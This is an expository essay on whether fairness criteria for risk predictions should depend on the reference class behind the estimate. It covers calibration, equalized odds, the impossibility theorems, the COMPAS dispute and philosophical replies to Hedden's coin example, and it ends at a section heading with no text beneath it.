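# Should fairness criteria for predictions about people depend on the reference class behind the risk estimate?

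## Risk estimates, reference classes and fairness criteria

A risk estimate is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an outcome is for a particular person. Insurers estimate the chance that a driver will cause an accident, banks the chance that a borrower will default, and hospitals the chance that a patient will return within weeks of discharge. In many American states and localities, officials who set bail, pass sentence or grant parole consult an estimate of the chance that the person will commit another crime. Almost all of these estimates are based on records of what other people did or what happened to them.

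Algorithmic fairness studies when risk estimates, and the software that produces them, treat people unfairly. The field took shape around 2016 and draws on computer science, philosophy and law. Much of the work concerns statistical criteria, which compare predictions with actual outcomes and require some rate, such as the rate of false alarms, to be equal across groups, such as men and women or Black and white defendants. These criteria are calculated the same way whether an estimate is based on a person's own past or on other people's, but some philosophers think the difference matters ethically.

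Their disagreement depends on the reference class, the set of cases whose observed frequency someone uses to estimate a probability for a particular case.

### From past frequencies to one person

The simplest way to estimate a probability from past cases is to count. If a coin lands heads 620 times in 1,000 tosses, 0.62 is a sensible estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) explain in *People are not coins* that this requires tossing the coin in the same manner under the same conditions, and that the coin must not change during or after the counting. Under those conditions, the estimate can be made as precise as desired by adding more tosses.

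To estimate a fifty-year-old woman's chance of dying of cancer within ten years, a researcher can follow 1,000 other fifty-year-olds, since her own ten years can't be repeated. The share who die of cancer in that time is then assigned as a probability to every new fifty-year-old selected in the same way. Viganò and colleagues liken this to throwing 1,000 coins once each. The share of heads is an unbiased estimate of each coin's chance if all the coins have the same chance, but the count alone can't show whether they do. If 500 of the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other 500 land heads 80% of the time, about 500 heads will come up, so an estimate of 0.5 predicts the total very well even though it is wrong for every coin.

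In what philosophers call a statistical syllogism, the first premise is that a certain share of Fs are G, and the second is that this person is an F. The conclusion is that the chance that this person is G equals that share. Counting establishes the first premise, but the second causes a problem because the person is also an H and a K, and the rates of G among Hs and Ks may be quite different.

Machine learning takes the same step by a more complex method. In supervised learning, which produces most risk estimates, a developer starts with records that pair each person's features (age, prior arrests, income) with a known outcome. An algorithm fits a rule, such as the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, to some of the records, and the developer tests the rule on the rest. The rule interpolates between cases, so it can give an estimate for a person even if nobody in the records shares all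 of that person's features. This makes the reference class harder to see than in an insurer's table of rates by age, but the estimate still depends on one, because the choice of features and the shape of the rule determine whose outcomes count toward each person's estimate, and with what weight.

### The reference class problem

In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn observed in *The Logic of Chance* that each thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman of fifty, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty and people with consumption survive to that age at different rates. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who held that probabilities are frequencies, later named this the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes with different frequencies,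 and there is no obvious way to determine which frequency is its probability.

A well-known puzzle about legal evidence shows how much the answers can differ. L. Jonathan Cohen invented it in 1977, and Renée Jorgensen Bolinger uses it in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*. In her opening version, 25 people pay to enter an event, but 500 are in the stands. Those who paid used cash and got no tickets. Alfred is in the crowd, and on this evidence alone the chance that he failed to pay is 0.95. A civil court needs only a balance of probabilities to hold someone liable, yet it seems wrong to fine Alfred based on that number.

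In a variant of the example, 99% of the crowd got in without paying. Alfred is a former Boy Scout and a Canadian. Nine of the ten former Scouts present paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred's chance of not having paid is therefore 0.99 as an attendee, 0.1 as a former Scout and about 0.33 as a Canadian. All the counts are correct, but the first implies that he almost certainly didn't pay, and the other two imply that he probably did.

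Choosing the narrowest class doesn't work here, because Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout and that class holds no data except the fact in dispute. Real cases have a milder form of the same difficulty. If 50 of the 1,000 fifty-year-olds die of cancer, the estimate is 5%, with a margin of sampling error a little over one percentage point either way. If the class is restricted to the 40 people who also share the woman's occupation, smoking history and family history, and two of them die of cancer, the estimate is still 5%, but the margin grows to almost seven points. Each added detail makes the class more like her but the frequency in it less reliable, and there are many orders in which to add the details.

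Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that dropping the idea that probabilities are frequencies doesn't avoid the reference class problem, because the main rival accounts of probability face their own forms of it.

### Two contrasts that are easy to confuse

Whether an outcome is repeatable or one-off is a property of the outcome itself. A repeatable outcome, such as lateness, can occur again and again for the same person under similar conditions. One-off outcomes include death and a person's conduct after one particular release from jail.

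A separate contrast is between individual-based estimates, which use only data about the person concerned, and group-based estimates, which use data about other people. Viganò and colleagues call these "h-individual" and "h-group" probabilities (the h stands for "human") and introduce them with a coin and a defendant. They explain that an estimate for the defendant needs other people's records because nobody can release him more than once. The two contrasts coincide in these examples. But Viganò and colleagues also note that people pool data in many cases where repetition is possible, because watching many people briefly is cheaper and quicker than watching one person for years. The two contrasts can therefore combine in four ways.

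| | Own data only | Other people's data |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable outcome | A coin with 1,000 recorded tosses; a friend who is habitually late | A new driver, whose premium comes from other drivers' accidents |
| One-off outcome | Nearly empty: there are no earlier instances to count | Death within ten years; reoffending after a particular release |

A new driver has no record, so her insurer has to use other people's. But driving is a repeated activity, and after ten years she will have a history that the insurer could in principle use alone to set her price. A defendant awaiting release has no such prospect, because by the time the outcome is known, there is no longer any need to predict it.

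Keeping the contrasts separate matters because they lead to different complaints, and an argument that establishes one complaint does not by itself establish the other. "Why should I pay for how other people my age drive?" is a complaint about whose data the insurer used. It applies fully to a new driver, who has no driving record yet. "A frequency cannot tell you what I will do on this one occasion" is a complaint about one-off outcomes, and it would remain even if the frequency came from the speaker's own life.

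A person's own history adds little useful data to the nearly empty cell. A man on his fourth release has only three earlier releases to count, and he was younger then, perhaps with other friends or another drug habit. Viganò and colleagues argue that, for crime in general, nobody can observe a single life long enough to estimate accurately that person's chance of offending in the next month, and that people change in the meantime.

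The word "group" is also ambiguous. A group-based estimate is one that uses other people's data. In "group fairness," the groups are races, sexes or other classes across which someone compares a tool's results. These comparison groups need not be related to the reference class behind the estimate. For example, an insurer can use a reference class defined by age and mileage to estimate accident risk, then check whether the estimates are equally good for two comparison groups, men and women. An insurer could also price each driver on that driver's own record alone and still compare the results for men and women.

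### What the criteria require

Suppose a tool scores every defendant and flags as high-risk everyone who scores above some threshold. A defendant counts as a reoffender if they reoffend within two years. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who are reoffenders. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who are not flagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are reoffenders.

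The fairness criteria that matter most here are based on these quantities. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across comparison groups. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values. Statistical parity requires that the tool flag the same share of each group, regardless of what the members go on to do.

Calibration within groups applies to the scores and needs no threshold. Among people given score r, the share with the outcome must be r in every comparison group. If the tool gives 200 women and 300 men a score of 0.4, calibration requires that about 80 of the women and 120 of the men reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) uses a weaker version, in which the share must be the same in both groups but need not equal the score.

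Calibration and predictive parity seem similar, but Chouldechova warns that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold. For example, a perfectly calibrated score might take only two values above the threshold, 0.6 and 0.9. If 80 of 100 flagged people in one group score 0.9, but only 20 of 100 in the other do, then 84 of the flagged people reoffend in the first group and 66 in the second. Predictive parity fails because flagged people in the first group are more likely to reoffend, even though people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend in both groups.

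Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) lists eleven criteria, three for scores and eight for yes-or-no predictions, and groups most of them by motive. Calibration and predictive parity reflect the idea that a score or a flag should be equally good evidence whomever it describes. Equalized odds reflects the idea that people who behave alike should be treated alike. If two people both stay out of trouble, a difference in race should not make the tool more likely to have flagged one of them. A judge reading a score has reason to care about the evidence, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate. Hedden states the criteria in terms of expected rates, since even a perfectly good tool can produce unequal observed rates by chance, especially in small samples.

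Few writers defend statistical parity for predicting crime. Hedden notes that when base rates differ between groups, even a tool that flagged every future reoffender and nobody else would violate it. Chouldechova thinks statistical parity suits hiring and admissions, where the law may require proportional selection, but sets it aside for recidivism.

### Why no tool can satisfy them all

The four quantities are not independent. Take a group and write everything as a share of it. Reoffenders whom the tool flags make up p × (1 − FNR). If the flag has positive predictive value PPV, then for every correctly flagged person there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones. Divide the wrongly flagged share by 1 − p, the share of people who do not reoffend, and the false positive rate comes out:

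FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova published this identity, in which p, PPV and FNR determine FPR. So if two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same PPV in both, its false positive rates or its false negative rates must differ between the groups, unless it produces no false positives.

Suppose, for example, that predictions of reoffending have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and that 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend.

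| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reoffend, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Reoffend, not flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend, not flagged | 350 | 610 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False negative rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | about 0.13 |

A flag is correct 70% of the time in both groups, and the tool flags 70% of reoffenders in both. But non-reoffenders in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. This difference can arise without anyone building prejudice into the tool. The tool's owner could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.30 by flagging 210 of its 700 non-reoffenders and changing nothing else. A flag would then be correct only half the time in group B, compared with 70% in group A, and a judge would have reason to discount flags for members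 of group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. They considered calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which apply the idea behind equalized odds to scores instead of flags. Under the balance conditions, the average score must be the same in each group among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. They showed that a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

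A few lines of algebra show why. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who don't. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of reoffenders in it. For group A, 500x + 500y = 500, so x = 1 − y. For group B, 700x + 300y = 300, so x = (3/7)(1 − y). Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. This is perfect prediction.

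When groups have equal base rates, a tool can always satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though such a score may be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal.

Their model represents each person by a list of recorded features and treats everyone with the same list as indistinguishable. The tool's information about a person is the share of people with that list who have the outcome, which is a reference-class frequency. The proof assumes the tool has the true frequency for every list, so the conflict does not come from small samples or a badly chosen class. The same limits apply however the scores are produced, including when a human expert scores people by hunch or an insurer prices each driver solely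 on her own record.

### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that the news organization ProPublica examined in 2016. The COMPAS questionnaire covers prior arrests, crime among friends and family, employment, housing, drug use and personality, but not race. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

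ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to public records by name and date of birth. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, which is not the same as a new crime. To compare errors, they used 7,214 people with two years of records and counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk."

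| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who were not rearrested to have had a higher-risk score. Among defendants who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have had a low-risk score. Northpointe answered that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both races, and academic critics added that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova's analysis of the same data supported both replies. It found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and satisfied predictive parity for cutoffs of 4 and above. But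 COMPAS failed error rate balance, her name for equalized odds, across the range of cutoffs.

Both sides had correct figures, but ProPublica had checked equalized odds, while its opponents had checked calibration and predictive parity. Their conclusions differed because these criteria use different denominators, which are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, for example, defines the false positive rate as the share of mistakes among people predicted to have the trait. That share is 1 − PPV, and in ProPublica's table it is 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so it does not show the disparity against Black defendants that ProPublica reported.

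Chouldechova's identity gives a rough estimate of how much the base rates contribute to the gap in false positive rates. The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates accounts for a factor of about 1.6. A further factor of about 1.4 arises because the tool flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, while the somewhat higher PPV among Black defendants slightly reduces the ratio. Unequal base rates and predictive parity therefore made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable, but not this particular one. Other cutoffs could have produced more imbalance in one kind of error and less in the other.

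A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that the reporters had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in their two-year file. With a proper cutoff on the date of screening, the overall recidivism rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. This is expected, because each error rate is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not, and the extra reoffenders change the ratio between the two groups. ProPublica's central finding still holds, but the base rates and predictive values in the table above are too high.

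The reporters compared defendants by sex as well as by race. Among defendants with a high score, they estimated that 61.2% of the men and 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years. A high score was thus weaker evidence of reoffending for a woman than for a man, so the tool was close to calibrated across race but well short of it across sex. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County was not using it. Whether a tool is "calibrated within groups" always depends on which groups are compared.

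### The question

Arithmetic shows that the criteria conflict, but it cannot show which of them, if any, fairness requires. Chouldechova herself insists that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. So the right criteria could depend on the kind of estimate being judged, and in particular on whose past it came from.

Hedden uses an imagined case in which people receive coins to argue that none of the eleven criteria, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fair prediction. Viganò and colleagues reply that his case involves only individual-based estimates. In their view, a prediction from other people's data is pro tanto wrong (wrong in one respect, though other reasons may outweigh it), and it may become fair overall only if something like equalized odds holds. A more skeptical answer is that the distinction between the two kinds of estimate cannot justify different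 fairness criteria, because even a person's own record means little without generalizations about people. Some computer scientists prefer not to rely on any single reference class and propose multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within each group in a large, specified collection of overlapping groups.

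## The view that the same criteria apply to every prediction

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden asks which criteria a prediction must satisfy to be fair. His answer applies to every kind of prediction, regardless of whose records the predictor used.

A necessary condition for fairness must hold in every fair case, so one fair case that violates it, however odd, is enough to refute it. A fair case that satisfies the condition does not prove it necessary, because the condition may still fail in another fair case. People disagree about which real prediction tools are fair, so Hedden tests the criteria with coins.

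He also asks only whether a procedure is unfair to individuals in virtue of their membership in a group, which roughly means that the membership causes or explains how the procedure treats them. An interviewer who marks down a candidate for poor eye contact may well be unfair, but not in this sense if the eye contact is unrelated to the candidate's race or sex.

### The coins and the two rooms

Everyone in a population receives a coin at random and then goes, again at random, to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the number on each person's label as that person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. No coin is labeled exactly 0.5.

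Hedden considers this procedure perfectly fair, and in a 2020 blog post calls its fairness "bedrock." It ignores the rooms and looks at the label, which is clearly the right thing to look at. The label isn't a proxy for the room, since people were assigned to rooms at random. No other procedure can be expected to predict as well.

Someone might object that the procedure is fair only because nothing depends on it. Hedden answers that anyone who says this already accepts that the procedure is fair, and that it would be more natural to blame any unfairness on the later decisions than on the predictions. He adds that the example could include payoffs that depend on the prediction and the toss. Luck would then matter a great deal, but nobody would be treated differently because of their room.

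Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. For simplicity, suppose the coins land heads at exactly the labeled rates. In room A, 9 of the 0.75 coins and 1 of the 0.125 coins land heads. In room B, 6 of the 0.6 coins and 4 of the 0.4 coins do. The base rate in both rooms is therefore 10 in 20.

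| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Positive predictive value | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Negative predictive value | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads per actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |
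| Average score, coins that land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coins that land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

In each room, ten people's coins land tails. Three of those people in room A have 0.75 coins, for which the predictor wrongly predicted heads, so the false positive rate is 3/10. In room B, four have 0.6 coins, so the rate is 4/10. Ten people's coins also land heads in each room. In room A, nine of them scored 0.75 and one scored 0.125, so their average score is (9 × 0.75 + 0.125)/10 = 0.6875. In room B, six scored 0.6 and four scored 0.4, so the average is (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4)/10 = 0.52.

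Each row of the table covers one of Hedden's criteria, and the rooms differ on every row. The impossibility theorems can't explain this, because they apply only when base rates are unequal.

Calibration is the only criterion that cannot fail. Everyone who scores 0.75 has a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads, so the expected share of heads among them is 0.75 in either room and in any other group. The observed share can differ, since only seven of 12 such coins might land heads, but Hedden's criteria concern expected rates.

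Hedden also rejects a weaker defense of equalized odds, that unequal error rates always count somewhat against a procedure even if other considerations outweigh them. If a procedure is perfectly fair, there is no unfairness to outweigh, so its unequal error rates aren't even pro tanto unfair.

### Clear cases and close calls

The error rates differ because room A's coins have biases far from 0.5, so the predictor is usually right about them, while room B's coins are all close to 0.5. The predictor would treat a 0.6 coin the same way in either room, but only room B has such coins.

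This is the problem of infra-marginality. A marginal case is one near the threshold for a positive prediction. On one view of fairness, a tool must treat marginal cases alike, so the least suspicious Black person it flags should be exactly as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags. Error rates are a poor check on this because they also depend on cases far from the threshold. If someone replaced the twelve 0.75 coins in room A with 0.95 coins, the predictor would make the same yes-or-no predictions, but the room's false positive rate would fall from 30% to about 8%.

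*Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) notes that machine learning practitioners still commonly use error rates to look for bias, despite this sensitivity. Several popular fairness software toolkits, including Microsoft's Fairlearn, rely on them.

### From coins to people

Hedden argues that his point doesn't depend on the neatness of the coin example. Suppose a tool uses some set of features to predict reoffending or loan default, and anyone who scores x has a probability x of the behavior. If people are then assigned at random to rooms A and B, the error rates can differ between the rooms, just as they did with coins, depending on who goes where. Even if injustice affected how people came to have those features, the tool isn't unfair to anyone because of their room.

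Hedden supposes that each person's probability of reoffending equals their score, which is a stronger condition than calibration. Calibration requires only that half of the people who score 0.5 reoffend. Suppose 20 people all score 0.5, but ten have a 0.8 chance of reoffending and ten have a 0.2 chance. The score is calibrated for the 20 as a whole. If ten people go to each room at random, room A might receive seven of the high-chance people and three of the low-chance people. The expected number of reoffenders is then 6.2 in room A and 3.8 in room B, so calibration fails between the rooms even though the tool does not use room assignments. A split at least this uneven happens about 18% of the time. By Hedden's own method, this case would count against calibration too.

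Hedden can avoid that result because, where no physical chance is involved, he interprets the probabilities as those that a reasonable person who knows how the tool works would assign. Such a person couldn't tell the two kinds of people apart and would expect five reoffenders in each room, so calibration would hold. But it would hold because of what that person doesn't know, whereas in the original example it holds because of the coins themselves. Viganò and colleagues, who summarized their reply for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accept Hedden's conclusion for coins but not for most predictions about people.

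### Coins without labels

In a footnote, Hedden removes the labels from the coins. Everyone knows only that each coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. Calibration within each room then requires scoring everyone in room A at 0.1 and everyone in room B at 0.3. A predictor who knew that the rooms held the same number of people, but refused to consider which room each person was in, would have to give everyone 0.2. That score is correct on average, but too high for room A and too low for room B.

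Many people think a fair tool must be blind to group membership, and Hedden mentions this as a possible requirement. In this example, blindness and calibration conflict. Gathering more information, such as the missing labels, would often resolve the conflict, but it isn't always possible. Hedden suggests that perhaps every option is unfair in some respect, or perhaps calibration and blindness are not both necessary for fairness. In the second case, he is inclined to give up blindness.

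Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, also argues against blindness to race. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better among white defendants than among Black defendants. A tool with access to race could then count housing against white defendants and ignore it for Black defendants, which would make its predictions more accurate. Hellman thinks American law permits more of this use of race than developers usually assume.

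The case with unlabeled coins is closer to real risk assessment than the case with labeled ones, because the predictor knows only the group's rate. But every coin in a room has the same chance, so the room's rate is also correct for each coin. The rate for a mixed group of people might not be correct for each person in it.

### What Hedden leaves open

Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence that a tool relies on race or a proxy for it. The strength of this evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group has. He acknowledges that his two rooms are unusual in this respect, since real groups with equal base rates probably have fairly similar spreads of risk. A large gap in error rates between two such groups would therefore be more suspicious than the gap between the rooms.

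He is also cautious about calibration. The coin example shows that calibration survives this test, but not that it is necessary for fairness. His argument for calibration is that a score should be equally good evidence in every group. He adds that fairness may require only the weaker version that Chouldechova uses, since whether the observed rate equals the score is a matter of accuracy. Even full calibration probably isn't sufficient for fairness, since a tool's inner workings may matter too.

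The argument concerns predictions, and people can use a fair prediction unjustly. Hedden compares this with congestion pricing, which reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' income. He thinks a city would do better to keep the charge and cut taxes on low incomes than to exempt poor drivers. Similarly, a state worried about the effects of a fair risk tool could change the thresholds for bail or pay reparations for past injustice. If such remedies are politically impossible, he accepts that altering the tool may be the best option left, and sometimes the right one. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, likewise separates procedural fairness from distributive justice, and argues that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion.

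One response to the coin example is to restrict the criteria. Rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect how a coin lands, whereas race has such a history and influences people's features and behavior. So a defender could require equal error rates only between groups with a history of mistreatment. Hedden's example doesn't refute this restricted requirement, because neither his rooms nor the random groups in his extension have such a history. He separately argues against basing the requirement on harm, on the grounds that no statistical imbalance is harmful in every use. Whether a high false positive rate hurts a group depends on what happens to the people flagged, who might be jailed or might be offered free drug treatment.

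### Hellman and Grant on error rates

Hellman, a law professor, thinks the two sides of the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. In her view, predictive parity helps someone decide what to believe, while error rates are relevant to what they should do.

She imagines a medical test for two groups, Greens and Blues, that differ in how many of their members are sick. A positive result is correct about three-quarters of the time in either group, so a doctor can judge how much to trust it without knowing the patient's color. But the chance of a false positive is 59% for a healthy Green and 8% for a healthy Blue.

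How people should act on a result depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the evidence. Jurors may have to acquit John of punching Bill in a criminal trial but hold him liable in a civil one, even if they are equally confident in both trials that he did it. Hellman also describes an exam that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. Before calling it unfair to men, she would want to know whether its errors give them better or worse grades than they deserve.

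Hellman therefore focuses on the ratio of false positive to false negative rates. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that applied this ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to Black defendants would be discriminating. In her view, an error ratio expresses a standard of proof, so unequal ratios suggest that two groups face different standards. She treats this as a reason for suspicion, especially when one group has been mistreated in the past, but not as proof of unfairness. The data may be biased, or the tool may compound an earlier injustice.

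The ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though the standard in both is a label for anyone above 0.5. The ratio also depends on how far people are from the threshold, so it cannot just be another way of stating the standard. This doesn't refute Hellman's more cautious claim, because Hedden also allows that unequal ratios may be evidence of unfairness. Their main disagreement is about calibration, which Hedden thinks may be necessary for fairness and Hellman thinks mostly concerns belief.

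David Gray Grant defends equalized odds more directly. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, cites him alongside Hellman as a philosopher who tries to rehabilitate criteria that others have rejected. Grant changes what counts as an error by judging predictions against a fact about the person that is already settled when the decision is made, such as how strongly they are disposed to reoffend, whether or not they later do. A person with a 0.75 coin is disposed toward heads even if the coin lands tails, so a prediction of heads is correct. This means the predictor who reads the labels makes no errors in either room, and the coin example satisfies equalized odds.

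Grant's version of the criterion answers Hedden's counterexample but is much harder to check. ProPublica could count people who were flagged and not rearrested, but nobody can count people who were flagged despite a low disposition to reoffend, because an arrest record doesn't show how likely the arrest was. Grant accepts that people cannot always tell whether a procedure is fair. His version also requires everyone to have a definite level of risk before the outcome occurs, and it still generally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ.

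### Eva's drivers

Benjamin Eva argued in 2022 that calibration isn't necessary either. In his example, which Hu reproduces, an insurer scores drivers by credit history alone. Drivers with good credit get a risk score of 5%, and those with bad credit get 10%. With 800 drivers of each kind, the accidents would be as follows:

| | Risk score | Accidents per 800 drivers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
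| Young, good credit | 5% | 30 | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 30 | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 20 | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 40 | 5% |

Calibration fails between the age groups at both scores. Old drivers are safer than young drivers among those who score 5%, but more dangerous among those who score 10%. Each age group still has 60 accidents per 1,600 drivers and an average score of 7.5%. Because the two discrepancies cancel out, Eva concludes that the scores don't systematically favor either age group and are fair to both.

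Hu doubts that many people would share this judgment. Credit history makes no difference to accident rates among the young drivers, yet it doubles the score of half of them. And an old driver with good credit may not be consoled that old drivers with bad credit benefited. Hu has her own objection to calibration, that it doesn't settle what a score means for a particular person, but she thinks Eva's example has too little detail to test anyone's considered views about fairness.

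Eva instead proposes base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If one group defaults on 10% of its loans and another on 6%, their average scores must differ by four percentage points. The driver example satisfies this criterion, since both differences are zero. Hedden's two rooms also satisfy it, since the base rate and average score are 0.5 in each.

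Base rate tracking can detect a problem that the weaker version of calibration misses. Suppose that in each of two groups, 50% of people who score 0.9 and 40% of people who score 0.1 reoffend. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second score 0.9, and the rest score 0.1, the average scores are 0.74 and 0.26, but the base rates are 48% and 42%. The gap between the average scores is 48 percentage points, while the gap between the base rates is six. This matters for COMPAS, which satisfies the weaker version of calibration, as *Reevaluating COMPAS* notes in a discussion of Eva's criterion.

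But base rate tracking constrains only averages. An insurer could randomly shuffle the scores among old drivers, and separately among young ones, without violating it. It therefore gives individual drivers very little protection.

In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still incompatible with equalized odds, except in trivial cases. To see why for scores, let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it, and suppose both are the same in two groups with base rates p and q. The groups' average scores are x + p(y − x) and x + q(y − x), which differ by (p − q)(y − x). Base rate tracking requires this difference to be p − q. If p and q are unequal, y − x must be 1, which is possible only if every prediction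 is perfect.

The theorems don't rule out every combination of a calibration-like requirement with equal error rates. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) introduced a weaker criterion called Spanning, which follows from calibration, keeps some of its properties and is compatible with equalized odds in nontrivial cases.

### Lippert-Rasmussen on hiring

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen tests calibration against ordinary judgments about hiring. In the example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining the necessary experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified applicants, among both men and women.

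| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Qualified, judged unqualified | 18 | 2 |
| Unqualified, judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Unqualified, judged unqualified | 288 | 432 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those judged qualified who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

Researchers often test for hiring bias with audit studies, in which they send employers identical applications under male and female names. An audit of this committee would find no bias, because changing an applicant's gender never changes the verdict. Yet a favorable verdict is much stronger evidence that a man is qualified than that a woman is. This violates predictive parity, which Hedden already considers unnecessary. It counts against calibration only if one treats the committee's verdict as a score with two values, as Lippert-Rasmussen does.

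Hedden's reason for calibration was that without it, people seem to be treated differently because of their group. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that in this case the committee applies the same standard to everyone and could achieve calibration only by treating men and women differently. He also imagines that the committee gives every man five extra points. Men judged qualified might still be more likely to be qualified than women judged qualified, so on the calibration view men could still complain of bias against them, which he finds hard to accept.

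The disagreement is much like the one over unlabeled coins. Gender carries information about the applicants that the committee doesn't use, just as the room carries information about the coins. When blindness and calibration conflict, Hedden would rather give up blindness, while Lippert-Rasmussen thinks a blind committee is fair and calibration isn't required.

Lippert-Rasmussen extends the point to an argument by the philosopher Robert Long, who defends calibration against equal false positive rates. Long considers a Black defendant who was detained but wouldn't have reoffended. COMPAS doesn't use race, so it would have given a white defendant with the same answers the same score. The false positive rates alone therefore give the defendant no reason to wish he had belonged to the other group, so he has no complaint about the procedure. Lippert-Rasmussen applies the same reasoning to an unqualified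 man whom the committee rejects. A woman with the same application would have got the same verdict, so he has no complaint about the lack of calibration. If Long's argument shows that unequal error rates needn't be unfair, it shows the same for miscalibration that results from different base rates.

Lippert-Rasmussen is more confident that hiring and sentencing should be judged by the same criteria than about which criterion to give up. He leans toward allowing departures from calibration, at least in principle, to equalize error rates. But he doesn't recommend that judges adjust scores by race, because preventing crime and maintaining legitimacy also matter. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, he suggests that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness.

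He also considers whether the source of the evidence could justify treating the two settings differently. Job applicants mostly provide evidence about themselves, whereas COMPAS uses information that is less individual. To test this, he imagines an employer who assesses applicants from statistics about the groups they belong to, and a version of COMPAS that uses only individual information. He conjectures that people's views about calibration would not change in either setting, and he puts the burden of proof on those who think the settings differ.

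## The view that predictions from other people's data need further constraints

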